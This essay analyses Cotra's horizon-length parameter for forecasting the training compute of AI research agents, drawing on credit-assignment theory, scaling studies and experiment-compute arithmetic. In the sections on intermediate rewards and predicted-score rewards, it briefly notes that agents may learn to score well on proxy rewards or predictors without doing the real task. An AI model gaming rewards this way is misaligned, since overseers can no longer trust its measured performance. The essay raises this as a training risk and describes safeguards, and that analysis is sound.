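She also changed her mind about whether the model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, a requirement that had raised her median horizon to several subjective hours. She hadn't seen much evidence that training for efficient learning had become cheaper, but she now thought the first transformative models might not need it. Coding models that learned inefficiently, over short horizons, and worked on problems close to their training data might speed up AI research enormously, and models that learned more efficiently could come later. Coding models also had a lot of code to train on, and code contains most of the reasoning that went into writing it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind the result.

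Finally, she put significant weight on the possibility that training would take about as much computation as scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain. She had thought of this in 2020 but not modelled it separately. In that case the horizon would be about one subjective second, compared with a median of 32 subjective seconds for her short band. Developers could still fine-tune the model with rewards, as long as this took many orders of magnitude less data than pretraining.

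If she was right, a model that does machine-learning research could have an average horizon of seconds even if every experiment it runs takes a day. The research cycles would be a tiny part of its training, and it would learn most of what it needs from text and code, where feedback comes with every token.

Some readers thought she was too optimistic about how much such a model would achieve, but their objections aren't reasons to raise H, because they concern how useful the model would be once developers had trained it. One reader argued that compute is often a bottleneck in AI research, even for small experiments, so replacing the human researchers wouldn't speed things up as much as she assumed. If so, a research model could take little compute to train and still spend most of its time waiting for GPUs. Another reader doubted that small changes to architectures and loss functions would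 add up to order-of-magnitude improvements.

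## Does more computation between feedback signals require proportionally more training compute?

Counting tokens instead of waiting time gives the right amount of computation per data point. But training compute also depends on how many data points the model needs, which the formula gives as K × P^α, an expression that doesn't include H. Using the formula therefore means assuming that a model with a ten times longer horizon needs the same number of data points, each taking ten times as much compute.

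Training compute could rise more than proportionally. Suppose the research agent processed 300,000 tokens per experiment instead of 30,000. At Cotra's central value for F, each data point would take 1e21 FLOP instead of 1e20. If the longer episode also made it harder to tell which of the agent's decisions led to the result, the trainers would need more episodes too. With ten times as many episodes, training would take a hundred times as much compute.

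Cotra's definition partly hides this problem, because H already includes any extra episodes trainers need to average out noise. Given that definition, it would be surprising if training compute weren't roughly proportional to H. But using the token horizon as the value of H is doubtful, because the token horizon covers only a single episode.

### Crediting one reward to many decisions

Developers often train language-model agents with policy gradients, a kind of reinforcement learning. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The trainers let it attempt a task, score the attempt, and then adjust the parameters so that the tokens in high-scoring attempts become more likely. In the simplest version, the adjustment from one attempt is

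g = R × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T)

R is the reward and T is the number of tokens the model wrote. Each s is the gradient of one token's log probability, which is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more likely.

The same reward R multiplies every term. If an experiment succeeds even though the agent spent half its tokens on a pointless detour, the adjustment makes the detour more likely too. Over many attempts this evens out, since pointless detours are no more common in successes than in failures, but the adjustment from a single attempt is mostly noise. The credit assignment problem is the task of working out which decisions contributed to the reward.

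Longer attempts are noisier. In *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026), the sum of the s terms behaves like a random walk, whose variance grows in proportion to the number of steps. Averaging over n attempts divides the variance by n, so if each attempt had ten times as many tokens, trainers would need about ten times as many attempts to get an equally good adjustment. Trainers normally remove some of the noise by subtracting a baseline from R, such as the average score on the same task, but training on long responses can still collapse.

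*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) has a proof along these lines for rewards between 0 and 1. The upper bound on the noise grows linearly with the number of steps, so the number of attempts per adjustment may have to grow with it. Each attempt is also longer, so total computation could grow with the square of the horizon. This is probably close to a worst case. The bound assumes that the signal, meaning the average adjustment over infinitely many attempts, doesn't shrink as episodes get longer. In the paper's control tasks, the signal grew, which offsets some of the noise. If the square of the signal grew as fast as the noise, the number of attempts would stay the same and total computation would again be proportional to the horizon.

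The noise depends on how many tokens the model writes, not on how many it processes, and waiting adds to neither number. *TRACE* (2026), a method for training agents that use tools, takes gradients only through the model's own text, because the tools' outputs aren't the model's decisions. In the running example, up to half of the 30,000 tokens are notes and logs that the agent reads. If the logs were ten times as long, the data point would take roughly 2.5 times as much compute, but there would be no extra decisions to credit. Cotra similarly expected that inserting a blank frame between every two frames of an Atari game would simply double the training computation.

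### A test with handwritten digits

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested how the amount of training needed depends on the horizon and discussed what their results mean for Cotra's forecast.

The task is to name handwritten digits. The network sees one digit at a time and immediately gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. The digits come in random order, so no answer affects what happens later. The researchers lengthened the horizon artificially by having the training algorithm credit each reward to earlier answers as well. The discount rate γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1), where h is the horizon in answers, sets how far back the credit goes. At h = 1, γ is 0 and each answer gets credit only for its own reward. At h = 256, the longest horizon they tried, γ is about 0.992, so each answer also gets credit for many later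 rewards that it did not affect.

The task is simple enough that they could predict the noise. The variance of the gradient is approximately

Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is the task's own noise, and Π is the noise from crediting the wrong answers. Neither depends on h. The bracket is 0 at h = 1 and about 254 at h = 256, so the variance rises almost linearly with h from a nonzero value. The number of answers a network needs to reach a given accuracy should rise in the same way.

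They trained networks whose sizes spanned a factor of 512, each on about 34 million answers, and counted how many answers it took to reach 99% accuracy. The counts followed the predicted line closely, though the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. At the shortest horizons, the count fell as the horizon grew, which suggests that some training settings were badly tuned.

They also found that the best network size grows as a power law in the compute budget. A longer horizon mainly changed the coefficient, not the exponent, so networks of every size needed more computation by about the same factor. Similarly, H in Cotra's formula multiplies training compute without changing α. The exponent did change somewhat at long horizons, but the researchers think this is because the larger networks hadn't trained for long enough.

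The training needed grows less than proportionally with the horizon because part of it is fixed. If the fixed part and the part that grows with the horizon are equal at a horizon of 100, a horizon of 1,000 needs 5.5 times as much training, not ten times. The training needed becomes proportional to the horizon only once the fixed part is negligible, and Hilton and colleagues say it's unclear whether that ever happens in realistic tasks.

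This suggests that Cotra's formula overstates the effect of long horizons, but the experiment leaves out several factors that could make the effect larger. The network always processes one picture per reward, so the extra training compute comes entirely from misplaced credit. A research agent with one reward per episode would also do more processing for each reward. The digit task also requires no exploration, whereas an agent may have to try many things before it gets any useful feedback.

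The difference between tasks is larger. A network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on a one-on-one version of Dota 2 as on the digit task with h = 1 before its size was worth the extra compute, although the exponents were very similar. Delayed rewards are a plausible reason, but the tasks also differ in nearly every other way.

Hilton and colleagues also have evidence on α. Across their tasks, the best network size grew as the compute budget to the power of roughly 0.4 to 0.8. Since the cost in Cotra's formula grows as P^(1+α), this corresponds to an α of 1.5 to 0.25, which includes her 0.8. They warn against taking their exponents literally, and think careful measurement might give 0.5 in every domain, which would make α equal to 1. For a model with 3e14 parameters, raising α from 0.8 to 1 would multiply the training cost by about 800 if K stayed the same, nearly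 as much as moving up one of Cotra's horizon bands.

### One reward for hours of work

Language-model agents have much longer episodes than a digit classifier. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, puts them at 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens. If these totals count each token only once, the episodes last 9 to more than 46 subjective hours. In one setup on SWE-bench, a set of software-engineering tasks, episodes averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or 12 subjective hours.

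In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much a model can learn per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning (RL). For most of pretraining, he estimates, each token gives the model about 3 bits of information it couldn't predict. A pass/fail reward in RL gives at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds about half the time. At a 90% success rate, it gives less than half a bit. Ord took 10,000 tokens as a typical episode for training early reasoning models, and guessed that the hardest tasks OpenAI's o3 could manage would take about a million output tokens. On these figures, the model would get less than one bit for every 10,000 to one million tokens it generates.

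By the same reasoning, the research agent gets one bit from a 30,000-token experiment, while a model in pretraining gets about 90,000 bits from reading the same number of tokens. An episode twice as long gives half as many bits per token, so on this argument alone the training compute required would be proportional to the token horizon.

But these are upper limits, and a model may learn less. A score for partial success can carry more than one bit. The bits also aren't equally useful, since knowing whether the agent finished its task may matter much more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

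If reinforcement learning were less efficient than pretraining by a constant factor, it would need more compute but wouldn't scale any worse. It scales worse if episodes get longer during training, as they did when DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model and the average response grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If episode length grows in proportion to the number of episodes so far, a hundred times as much compute is enough for only ten times as many episodes. Cotra's formula uses one H for the whole run, so it can't represent this growth.

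Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times as much compute at the time of use takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute in training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning. The models also differed in more than their horizons, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of H.

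### Could the number of episodes grow exponentially?

An agent can make the right decision and still fail because of a mistake many steps later, so the same decision can earn different rewards on different attempts. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), the resulting variance can grow exponentially with the horizon. The variance of a pass/fail reward can't exceed 1/4, so for such tasks the growth must be in the noise relative to the signal.

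Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, calculates how fast the signal fades. Suppose an early step may be good or bad, and the only evidence is whether the whole episode succeeds. Each later step blurs the difference, because good and bad situations can both lead to the same next situation. If at most a fraction η of the signal survives each step, then at most η^k survives k steps, and the number of episodes needed to tell good from bad grows as (1/η)^k. With n episodes, one can judge steps that are up to roughly

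ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η)

steps from the end, where Δ² measures how different the good and bad cases were to begin with.

For Emadi's example of a factory process with η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and 10,000 tested items, the formula gives a horizon of about 47 steps. Looking back twice as far, to 94 steps, would take 20 million items, or 2,000 times as many. Emadi writes that no sample size is enough for steps beyond this critical horizon, but the formula includes sample size, so more data does help, though very slowly. Repeating attempts from the same starting point also has limited value because their outcomes are correlated. If the correlation is 0.1, any number of attempts is equivalent to at most ten independent ones.

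If this described AI research, a forecast that assumed a proportional increase in training compute would be far too low. But the answer depends heavily on η. With η = 0.99, the same 10,000 episodes reach back about 756 steps, and if η is 1 the signal doesn't fade at all. The steps in the formula are stages of the work, not tokens, so an agent may write thousands of tokens in only a few dozen steps.

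It's hard to say what η would be for the research agent. Its choice of which change to test strongly affects the result, and its code stays in place until the run ends, so the signal from these early decisions probably survives quite well. An idea that it considers and then drops might barely affect the outcome. Emadi tested the theory on simulated chains and on language models solving grade-school math problems, which are much shorter tasks than running an experiment.

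### What shortens the horizon

More data doesn't always help, because some algorithms can't make use of it over long horizons. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, trained simulated robots on up to a billion recorded steps, 1,000 times as many as usual. All four standard methods they tried failed completely at the hardest of the four tasks, which required moving a series of cubes. Performance often leveled off far below 100%, and making one of the models up to 35 times larger didn't fix this.

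Park and colleagues attribute much of this to temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of each step from the estimated value of the next one. An error in one estimate carries over to the step before it, so errors build up along the episode. They tested this on a task in which the agent had to memorize a sequence of 256 to 4,096 actions, and found that the errors were larger further from the end. When they based each estimate on the one 64 steps later instead of the next one, the chain of estimates was 64 times shorter, and the same network did much better.

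On the robot tasks, looking several steps ahead also helped, as did splitting the model into one part that chose intermediate goals and another that worked out how to reach them. A method that did both was the only one to make real progress on all four tasks, although it didn't master them. GRPO, a method for training language models, has no separate model for estimating values, so this particular buildup of errors may not affect it. Breaking a long task into shorter ones can still help language models.

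One way to do this is to give rewards during the episode. In Emadi's theory, checking an intermediate step restarts the signal's decay, and if every step blurs the signal equally, evenly spaced checks work best. The number of checks must grow almost as fast as the episode's length, so the horizon between checks stays nearly constant. This shifts much of the burden to whoever does the checking.

Suppose the research agent's trainers also rewarded it, before the 24-hour run begins, for code that passes its tests. The first signal would come after 24,000 tokens and the second after another 6,000. The average would be 15,000 tokens per signal, or 5,000 subjective seconds, which is half the original token horizon. But the tests only show whether the code works, so the agent would still have to wait for the run to learn whether its idea was good.

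Researchers have tried many ways to produce intermediate rewards automatically. TRACE assigns credit at each point where the agent uses a tool. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) covers other approaches, including some that reward a search for how much information it finds, some that train a model to estimate progress, and one that has a second language model review the attempt afterwards. An agent may learn to do well on the intermediate rewards without doing the task. Emadi points out that if each of 100 steps is right 99% of the time, the average episode has 99 correct steps, but only 37% of episodes have no mistakes.

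Imitation shortens the horizon much further. A model that learns to predict an expert's records gets feedback on every token, even if the recorded project took months. But this requires enough records, and they must include the reasoning behind the expert's decisions.

Cotra also suggests training a separate model to predict human approval and using its predictions as rewards. Recognizing good work may take far fewer parameters than producing it. In that case, a modest number of human judgments would be enough to train this smaller model, which could then score the larger model's work as often as necessary.

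Long tasks may need only a few examples. Cotra imagines a game character with a complicated body that gets a reward for moving left for 10,000 time steps. Learning to move at all is difficult, but each attempt gives feedback quickly. Learning which way to go takes 10,000 steps per attempt, but it needs few attempts because there is almost nothing to learn. If N data points go to moving and M go to choosing a direction, the average horizon is about (N + 10,000 × M) / (N + M), which is close to 1 when N is much larger than 10,000 × M. She says it's unclear how well this describes real training, since nobody knows how to divide a network's capacity among its skills.

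### Averaging over several horizons

Cotra's decay model gives each timescale a fraction q of the data points left over by the shorter ones, where q represents how well skills transfer from short tasks to long ones. The model gives her results for q = 0.2 and q = 0.8 if it has ten timescales, each ten times as long as the last, from one subjective second to a billion, and the longest gets all the remaining data points. The same calculation gives the other two rows of the table.

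| q | Data points at the longest timescale | Effective horizon H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 4.4 subjective years |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 25 subjective days |
| 0.8 | 1 in 2 million | 15 subjective minutes |
| 0.9 | 1 in a billion | 9 subjective seconds |

The result is so sensitive because each timescale needs ten times as much computation per data point as the one before, but has only 1 − q times as many data points. At q = 0.9 these effects cancel, so every timescale takes about the same amount of computation. At q = 0.2, each timescale takes eight times as much as the one before, until the last, which takes nearly all of the total.

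If the longest task is one research cycle of 10,000 subjective seconds (2.8 subjective hours), there are only five timescales and q matters less. H is then about 28 subjective seconds for q = 0.8 and 70 subjective minutes for q = 0.2. Both are shorter than the cycle, but they differ by a factor of 150, and no experiment has established which value of q is closer to the truth.

Cotra also uses the human genome to guess how much long-horizon training a model might need. The genome contains about 7.5e8 bytes, and she suggests that this may limit how much evolution could have learned over whole lifetimes. With her constants, a model with 7.5e8 parameters needs about 1/30,000 as much data as a model with 3e14 parameters. If only that share of the data had a horizon of five subjective years, and the rest had very short horizons, the average horizon would be about an hour and a half. She is somewhat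 skeptical of the genome estimate in general, because if so little long-horizon data were enough, models should have been quicker to pick up new skills by 2020 than they were.

### Can anyone measure the horizon of a task?

Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a review by Villalobos, examines whether forecasters can use the horizon to estimate training compute. Balancing a pole on one's hand gives feedback in less than a second, while running a company can take months or years to do so, so their horizons could differ by eight orders of magnitude. Villalobos tentatively concludes that forecasters can't use the idea in practice, because horizons are too hard to measure and because developers can avoid much of the training compute through transfer and through curricula that start with easy versions of a task and gradually get harder.

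There are two ways to estimate a horizon. One is to train models of many sizes on the task and fit a scaling law. This is expensive and easy to get wrong, since even OpenAI made mistakes in its early scaling experiments on language, and the result applies only to the training method used. The other is to reason about how long the task's feedback takes to arrive. This probably gives estimates that are too high, because someone learning to run a company gets useful feedback long before the company succeeds or fails, and nobody knows how to divide the job into shorter parts or how much each part matters.

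A reader of the review thought its main problem was uncertainty about the exponent α, since measured values ranged from about 0.3 to 1.6. Villalobos disagreed. He thought α was more likely than not 1, but said the horizon would be hard to estimate even if α were known to be 1. Evidence from reinforcement-learning theory suggests that longer horizons need proportionally more samples when a model learns a task directly, without transfer or intermediate rewards.

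He suggests that forecasters might estimate each phase of training separately, with a horizon of one token for pretraining and a longer one for learning from human feedback, though he had not tested this. Otherwise, he thinks they should keep a broad distribution like Cotra's but perhaps lean toward its short end, because researchers have repeatedly found ways to turn long-horizon problems into short-horizon ones.

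## What if the experiment costs more compute than the agent?

Cotra's formula has no term for the computation used by the environment, which is whatever the model acts on and gets feedback from, such as a game, a simulated robot or a GPU running its experiments. This hardly matters for a board game, where keeping track of the pieces takes almost no computation, but a research agent's experiments may use most of the total.

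### Why Cotra left the environment out

Cotra left out the compute used by environments because she expected it to be small. If the model works only with text, code, images, audio or video, its environment is a stream of tokens or pixels, which takes very little compute compared with a large model. Some abstract mathematical environments might also need little compute yet be rich enough to produce very intelligent agents. She thought such environments would probably be enough to train a transformative model, though she wasn't confident.

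She was less sure about simulated worlds. She imagined one form of long-horizon training in which copies of an agent compete and cooperate in complex simulations, over episodes of several subjective years. Even there, she expected the model to use most of the computation. As she understood it, game-playing agents used about as much computation as the game engines did, and because those agents were far from perfect, developers could keep training larger models in the same games. So the computation used by environments wouldn't have to grow faster than the computation used by agents. If a simulation needed several intelligent characters, they could all be copies of the model in training.

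An environment that uses as much compute as the agent would double the estimate, which is a small error when the horizon itself may be off by several orders of magnitude. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* also assumes that simulation is "a small computational expense compared to running the model". But in her interview with Filan, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra said that a lack of data or environments could delay transformative AI even after developers can afford the compute.

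### The objection from simulated evolution

In a forum post, a critic challenged the assumption for Cotra's highest estimate, the one based on evolution. She arrives at 1e41 FLOP by multiplying about 1e16 seconds of evolution by 1e25 FLOP per second for all the nervous systems alive at any time. The critic pointed out that neurons fire in response to something, so a developer rerunning evolution would also have to simulate the world the animals lived in, just as a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board. The critic couldn't say how much compute this would add. Minecraft needs about 5e11 FLOP per second, while a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere might be far beyond any supercomputer.

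One reader estimated that using 4e24 FLOP per second to simulate the environment would add 40% to the compute needed for the neurons. Spread over the Earth's surface, that gives each 10 m by 10 m square about 1e12 FLOP per second, roughly what a good graphics card can do, and the reader thought this was probably enough. But the amount needed depends on what the simulation has to show in detail. About 1e21 nematode worms may be alive at any time, and a graphics card for each would raise the compute needed by about seven orders of magnitude, though the reader doubted that the worms mattered that much.

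Another worry was that the compute needed for simulations might fall more slowly than the forecast projects for training algorithms. Other readers replied that people can probably simulate a suitable world with much less compute than nature used. This disagreement made little difference to the forecast, because Cotra gives the evolution estimate only 10% of the weight.

Someone the critic consulted suggested a useful scale for omissions like this. If the environment adds 10% to the compute, the error is within the model's precision. If it takes as much compute as the neurons, the omission is concerning, and if it takes ten times as much, the omission is a mistake. Nobody could place simulated evolution on this scale, because nobody knows how detailed the simulated world would have to be. An AI research agent is much easier to place, because its environment runs on GPUs of known speed.

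### Adding experiment compute to the formula

Cotra's report doesn't contain the following correction, which is simple arithmetic on her formula. Let E be the experiment compute, the FLOP spent running the experiment itself, as distinct from running the agent that ordered it. Each data point then costs

F × H + E

Dividing by F converts this to subjective seconds and gives an equivalent horizon of

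H + E/F

E/F is how long the agent would have to think to use as much compute as its experiment. A forecaster can replace H with the equivalent horizon and keep the rest of the formula the same, as long as the experiment changes only the compute used per data point and not the number of data points the model needs.

In the running example, the experiment takes 24 hours on one GPU. At 1e15 FLOP per second, about the most that an Nvidia H100 can do, it uses 8.6e19 FLOP. With Cotra's F of 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, the agent's 10,000 subjective seconds use 1e20 FLOP, nearly the same amount. Dividing the experiment's compute, E, by F gives about 8,600 subjective seconds, and adding the agent's 10,000 gives an equivalent horizon of about 18,600, or 5.2 subjective hours. On the critic's scale, leaving out E is concerning but not yet a mistake.

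But Cotra's F describes a future model that uses ten times as much computation as the brain. A present-day model with 1e11 active parameters, meaning the ones it uses for any single token, needs about two FLOP per active parameter per token. It therefore uses about 6e15 FLOP to generate 30,000 tokens, and the experiment uses some 14,000 times as much. Adjusting the parameters afterwards takes a few times more computation than generating the text, but the experiment still uses far more than both together.

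For this smaller model, F is 6e11 FLOP per subjective second. E/F is then 1.4e8 subjective seconds, or about 4.6 subjective years, although the experiment is the same. The equivalent horizon therefore depends on the model as well as the task. A forecaster who multiplied the 4.6 years by Cotra's F of 1e16 would get 1.4e24 FLOP per data point, about 17,000 times too many. It's safer to work out F × H and E separately in FLOP and convert the sum at the end.

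Real experiments are often larger than the one in the example. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) reports 2,653 experiments in nine research settings, which took 171,862 hours on H100 GPUs. That is about 65 GPU-hours each, compared with 24 in the running example. The averages ranged from 16 GPU-hours for speeding up an already trained model to 407 for reinforcement learning on coding problems. At the H100's full speed, 65 GPU-hours are 2.3e20 FLOP, more than twice what the agent uses with Cotra's F and about 39,000 times what the present-day agent uses. GPUs seldom reach full speed, so these are upper estimates. But the models pretrained in these experiments had only 100 to 190 million parameters, which is tiny by a frontier developer's standards.

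AI research may also be an exception to Cotra's argument that the compute used by environments doesn't have to grow faster than the compute used by agents. A video game's engine uses the same compute however large the model playing it is, but improving large models eventually requires training large models. With her α of 0.8, E/F would grow by about 1.7 times with each doubling of the parameters if every experiment trained a model as large as the agent. E would grow more slowly if agents could do most of their work on small models, which may be possible.

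E matters less if research is only a small share of the training. Suppose, as before, that 1% of the data points are full research cycles and the rest take one subjective second each. The average data point then includes 1% of E. At Cotra's F, this raises the average horizon from 101 subjective seconds to about 187. For the present-day model, it adds about 17 subjective days, so even a few experiments account for most of the compute.

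### What the length of a wait reveals

Counting the agent's waiting time as thinking time is a mistake, but a long wait can still be evidence of a large E. If the experiment keeps a number of GPUs busy throughout the delay D, then

E/F = (number of GPUs) × (FLOP per second of each) × D / F

With Cotra's F, each GPU running at 1e15 FLOP per second adds a tenth of a subjective second per second of waiting, so with ten GPUs E/F equals the calendar time. With the present-day model's F, one GPU adds about 1,700 subjective seconds per second, so a forecaster who counted the 24-hour wait as part of the horizon would greatly underestimate the experiment's compute.

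The same formula explains why the calendar alone isn't enough. The table below gives D, E and E/F for several waits.

| What the agent waits for | D | E | E/F at F = 1e16 | E/F at F = 6e11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU training for 24 hours | 24 hours | 8.6e19 FLOP | 2.4 subjective hours | 4.6 subjective years |
| The same run after 6 hours in a queue | 30 hours | 8.6e19 FLOP | 2.4 subjective hours | 4.6 subjective years |
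| The same work split perfectly over 1,000 GPUs | 86 seconds | 8.6e19 FLOP | 2.4 subjective hours | 4.6 subjective years |
| A person's approval | 24 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 GPUs training for 30 days | 30 days | 2.6e24 FLOP | 8 subjective years | about 140,000 subjective years |

A delay is useful evidence of how much compute an experiment used if it comes from a large computation and the forecaster knows how many GPUs were running, but not if it comes from a queue, a person or a slow job that does little arithmetic. The simulated GPUs that Pakhomov and colleagues used are an extreme case, since an agent waits as long as it would for a real experiment but the replay uses almost no computation.

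Software can also make agents wait without doing much computation. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared four ways of giving a coding agent an isolated machine to work on. The time to start a machine varied by a factor of up to 110, and the projected machine time for a million episodes of 150 steps each varied by a factor of 1.8. They work for Daytona, which sells such machines, but their results still illustrate that hours of machine time don't measure FLOP either.

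### Smaller and shorter experiments

Developers already have to deal with E when they train research agents with reinforcement learning, because they must run the code from every attempt to score it. One processor can generate text for many attempts at once, but each experiment needs its own machine and GPU time. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason that running experiments becomes most of the cost of training in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*.

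One remedy is to make the experiments smaller. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, found that running an agent's code on ordinary machine-learning competition tasks took nearly 200 seconds on average, mostly because the datasets were large. Their system, SandMLE, has language models invent new tasks with only 50 to 200 data samples and a hidden rule to discover, because shrinking the existing datasets would have spoiled the fixed test sets and made the human scores useless for comparison. In one task, the agent must judge how severe road damage is from a blurred picture, and the answer depends on how much of the picture consists of edges. An experiment takes less than 15 seconds, over 13 times faster than before.

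This made it practical to train three Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning. On a set of real competitions, they won medals 20% to 67% more often, in relative terms, than models trained only to imitate examples. So lessons from tiny datasets can carry over to larger ones, at least for competition tasks. It's less clear that an agent could learn to improve the pretraining of a frontier model this way, since the benefits of some changes appear only at scale. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) similarly trains an agent to run experiments on language models. The agent chooses a configuration, such as the training settings, observes how well it performs, and reasons about what to try next, so that it can learn from small runs and then optimize large ones.

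Trainers can also stop runs early. If the running example's agent stops a failed run after two hours, E falls from 8.6e19 to 7.2e18 FLOP, and E/F at Cotra's F falls to 720 subjective seconds. But saving time can distort what the agent learns. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, found that when a system updates the model as results come in, quick experiments have too much influence, and the model learns to prefer fast solutions over better but slower ones. They corrected for this by accounting for each action's duration in the updates.

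### Reusing results and predicting new ones

Trainers can store the result of an experiment and reuse it without running the experiment again. If they use one result for many data points, each data point accounts for only a share of E. They can also reuse results from a company's ordinary research, which takes no extra experiment compute. But an agent will propose experiments that nobody has tried, so trainers have to predict their results from the stored ones.

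Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 a description of a research setting and a list of proposed changes, and asked it to predict how much each change would help. They compared its ranking with the real one using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.51 over five settings when the model had no stored results, and 0.77 when it had results from the same setting. Results from other settings helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a different group of five settings, all pretraining runs for small language models.

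The stored results mattered more than the choice of model. In one setting, Wang and colleagues tried 13 models, and the weakest with stored results did better than the strongest without them. Maximum thinking raised Claude Opus 5's score from 0.61 to only 0.65, while stored results raised it to 0.89 with little thinking. When it had to pick three of 16 proposals, it lost 58% less gain from missing the best one if it had stored results from the same setting.

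Predicting a ranking is easier than predicting a score, though. For reinforcement learning on code, the predictions were wrong by an average of 4.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 without stored results. Wang and colleagues also note that they didn't weigh the benefit against all the compute used to collect the records. If the GPUs ran at full speed, their 171,862 GPU-hours would come to about 6e23 FLOP, or roughly 7,000 runs of the running example. This would add less than 1% of E to each data point if spread over a million of them, but seven times E if spread over a thousand.

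Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, trained a small model to predict everything a program would print, including error messages and its final score. The training data was about 497,000 programs that agents had written for 17 competition tasks. The model's predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs on the same tasks, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger models they tried, which had no such training. It predicted the score to within 5% in 78.1% of cases, though copying the score of the most similar program did so in 55.6%. On three tasks it hadn't seen, its predictions matched the real output in 53.3% of cases, compared with 42.1% for the best larger model.

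The model also outputs a confidence estimate, so an agent can run a program only when the prediction looks unreliable. This cut the time spent on real runs by 30–40% without much change in how the agents' solutions ranked against human competitors. The method best suits a developer that already has a large archive of runs, since doing half a million runs in advance takes a lot of compute. Research also tends to move away from what is in the archive, and the drop from 77.9% to 53.3% suggests that predictions get worse where new results would be most valuable.

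Other tests have also found that models predict better than chance, and better still with related evidence:

- Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, collected 18,438 pairs of solutions and built an agent that predicts which is better before running anything. It converged six times faster than agents that ran everything, and its results were 6% better.
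- *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) includes a pilot with about 50 questions on the outcomes of language-model training runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's average error was 0.216 when it worked as an agent with a search tool, and 0.107 when it simply saw the full training curves of two to five related runs. For Claude Opus 5, the errors were 0.139 and 0.116.
- *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) covers a harder version of the problem, in which five frontier models had to predict the actual score of each of 288 ideas instead of choosing the better of two.

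Yang, Sarwar and colleagues used such predictions as rewards in training. A language model predicted the score of each attempt, and the researchers ran only about 10% of the groups of attempts. They used the real scores to correct the predictions, and gave the real runs more weight when the predictions were poor. Training was three to four times faster, and the agents were at least as good as those trained only on real runs. If the predictions took no time, this speed-up would mean that experiments had previously taken about 74–83% of the training time.

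The agent may learn to get high ratings from the predictor without getting good results in real runs. Random errors in the predictions average out over enough attempts, but a consistent bias doesn't. The proof by Yang, Sarwar and colleagues includes an error from bias that remains however long the training lasts, so they keep some real runs throughout. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a similar safeguard, in which trainers run a few of the proposals that the predictor rates highest and add the results to the predictor's records.

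None of these savings is large enough to make E negligible for the present-day model in the running example. If only 10% of the experiments were run, they would still use about 1,400 times as much compute as the agent. Making each one 13 times smaller as well would reduce that to about 110 times. For an agent with Cotra's F of 1e16, the same two savings would reduce E/F from 8,600 subjective seconds to about 66, and her original formula would be nearly right.

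## When does waiting limit training without adding to its compute bill?

An agent that waits a day for someone to approve its plan uses no computation in the meantime, so the wait adds nothing to the cost of training it. But the developer still has to wait, and when training has many sequential steps, the waits add up.

Developers train a model in a series of updates, each of which adjusts the parameters using a batch of results. Some updates have to happen in order, because their results must come from the model that the previous update produced. Let S be the number of these serial updates, and D the wall-clock delay. If every update needs fresh feedback, training lasts at least

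S × D

however many GPUs the developer owns. With 1,000 updates, five-minute experiments take about 3.5 days, 24-hour experiments take 2.7 years, and 30-day experiments take 82 years.

Large training runs usually last a few months. The table uses 1e7 seconds, or about 116 days, as a round figure.

| What each update waits for | D | Time for 1,000 serial updates | Serial updates in 1e7 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
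| An autoresearch experiment | 5 minutes | 3.5 days | about 33,000 |
| A typical job and evaluation for Zhou and colleagues' agents | 2 hours | 83 days | about 1,400 |
| The running example's experiment | 24 hours | 2.7 years | 115 |
| A 30-day training run | 30 days | 82 years | 3 |
| A three-month project, judged as a whole | 90 days | 246 years | 1 |

Such a run can fit 1,000 updates only if the delay is under 2.8 hours. Even a year-long run would fit only 365 updates from 24-hour experiments, so the exact length of frontier runs matters less than the size of S.

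S counts only the updates that need new results. Pretraining on text takes many updates, but the text already contains the right answers, so D is nearly zero.

### Why S can be small

Filan asked Cotra about a related problem. If training takes 1e30 FLOP and the computer performs 1e20 FLOP per second, the run lasts more than 100,000 days, so a developer who can afford the computation might still wait centuries for the model. Finishing in 1e7 seconds would require a thousand times as much hardware and a way to use it all in parallel.

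Cotra said that when a model needs 100 million data points, it's surprisingly often best to process 100,000 of them in parallel and take only 1,000 serial steps. She thought this was reasonably likely to hold for her low and middle estimates, which look more like existing training, but she was unsure about the evolution estimate and the longest horizons. Accounting for calendar time might therefore push back the late end of her forecast. She hadn't studied the effect of calendar time in depth because she was mainly interested in the chance that transformative AI comes soon.

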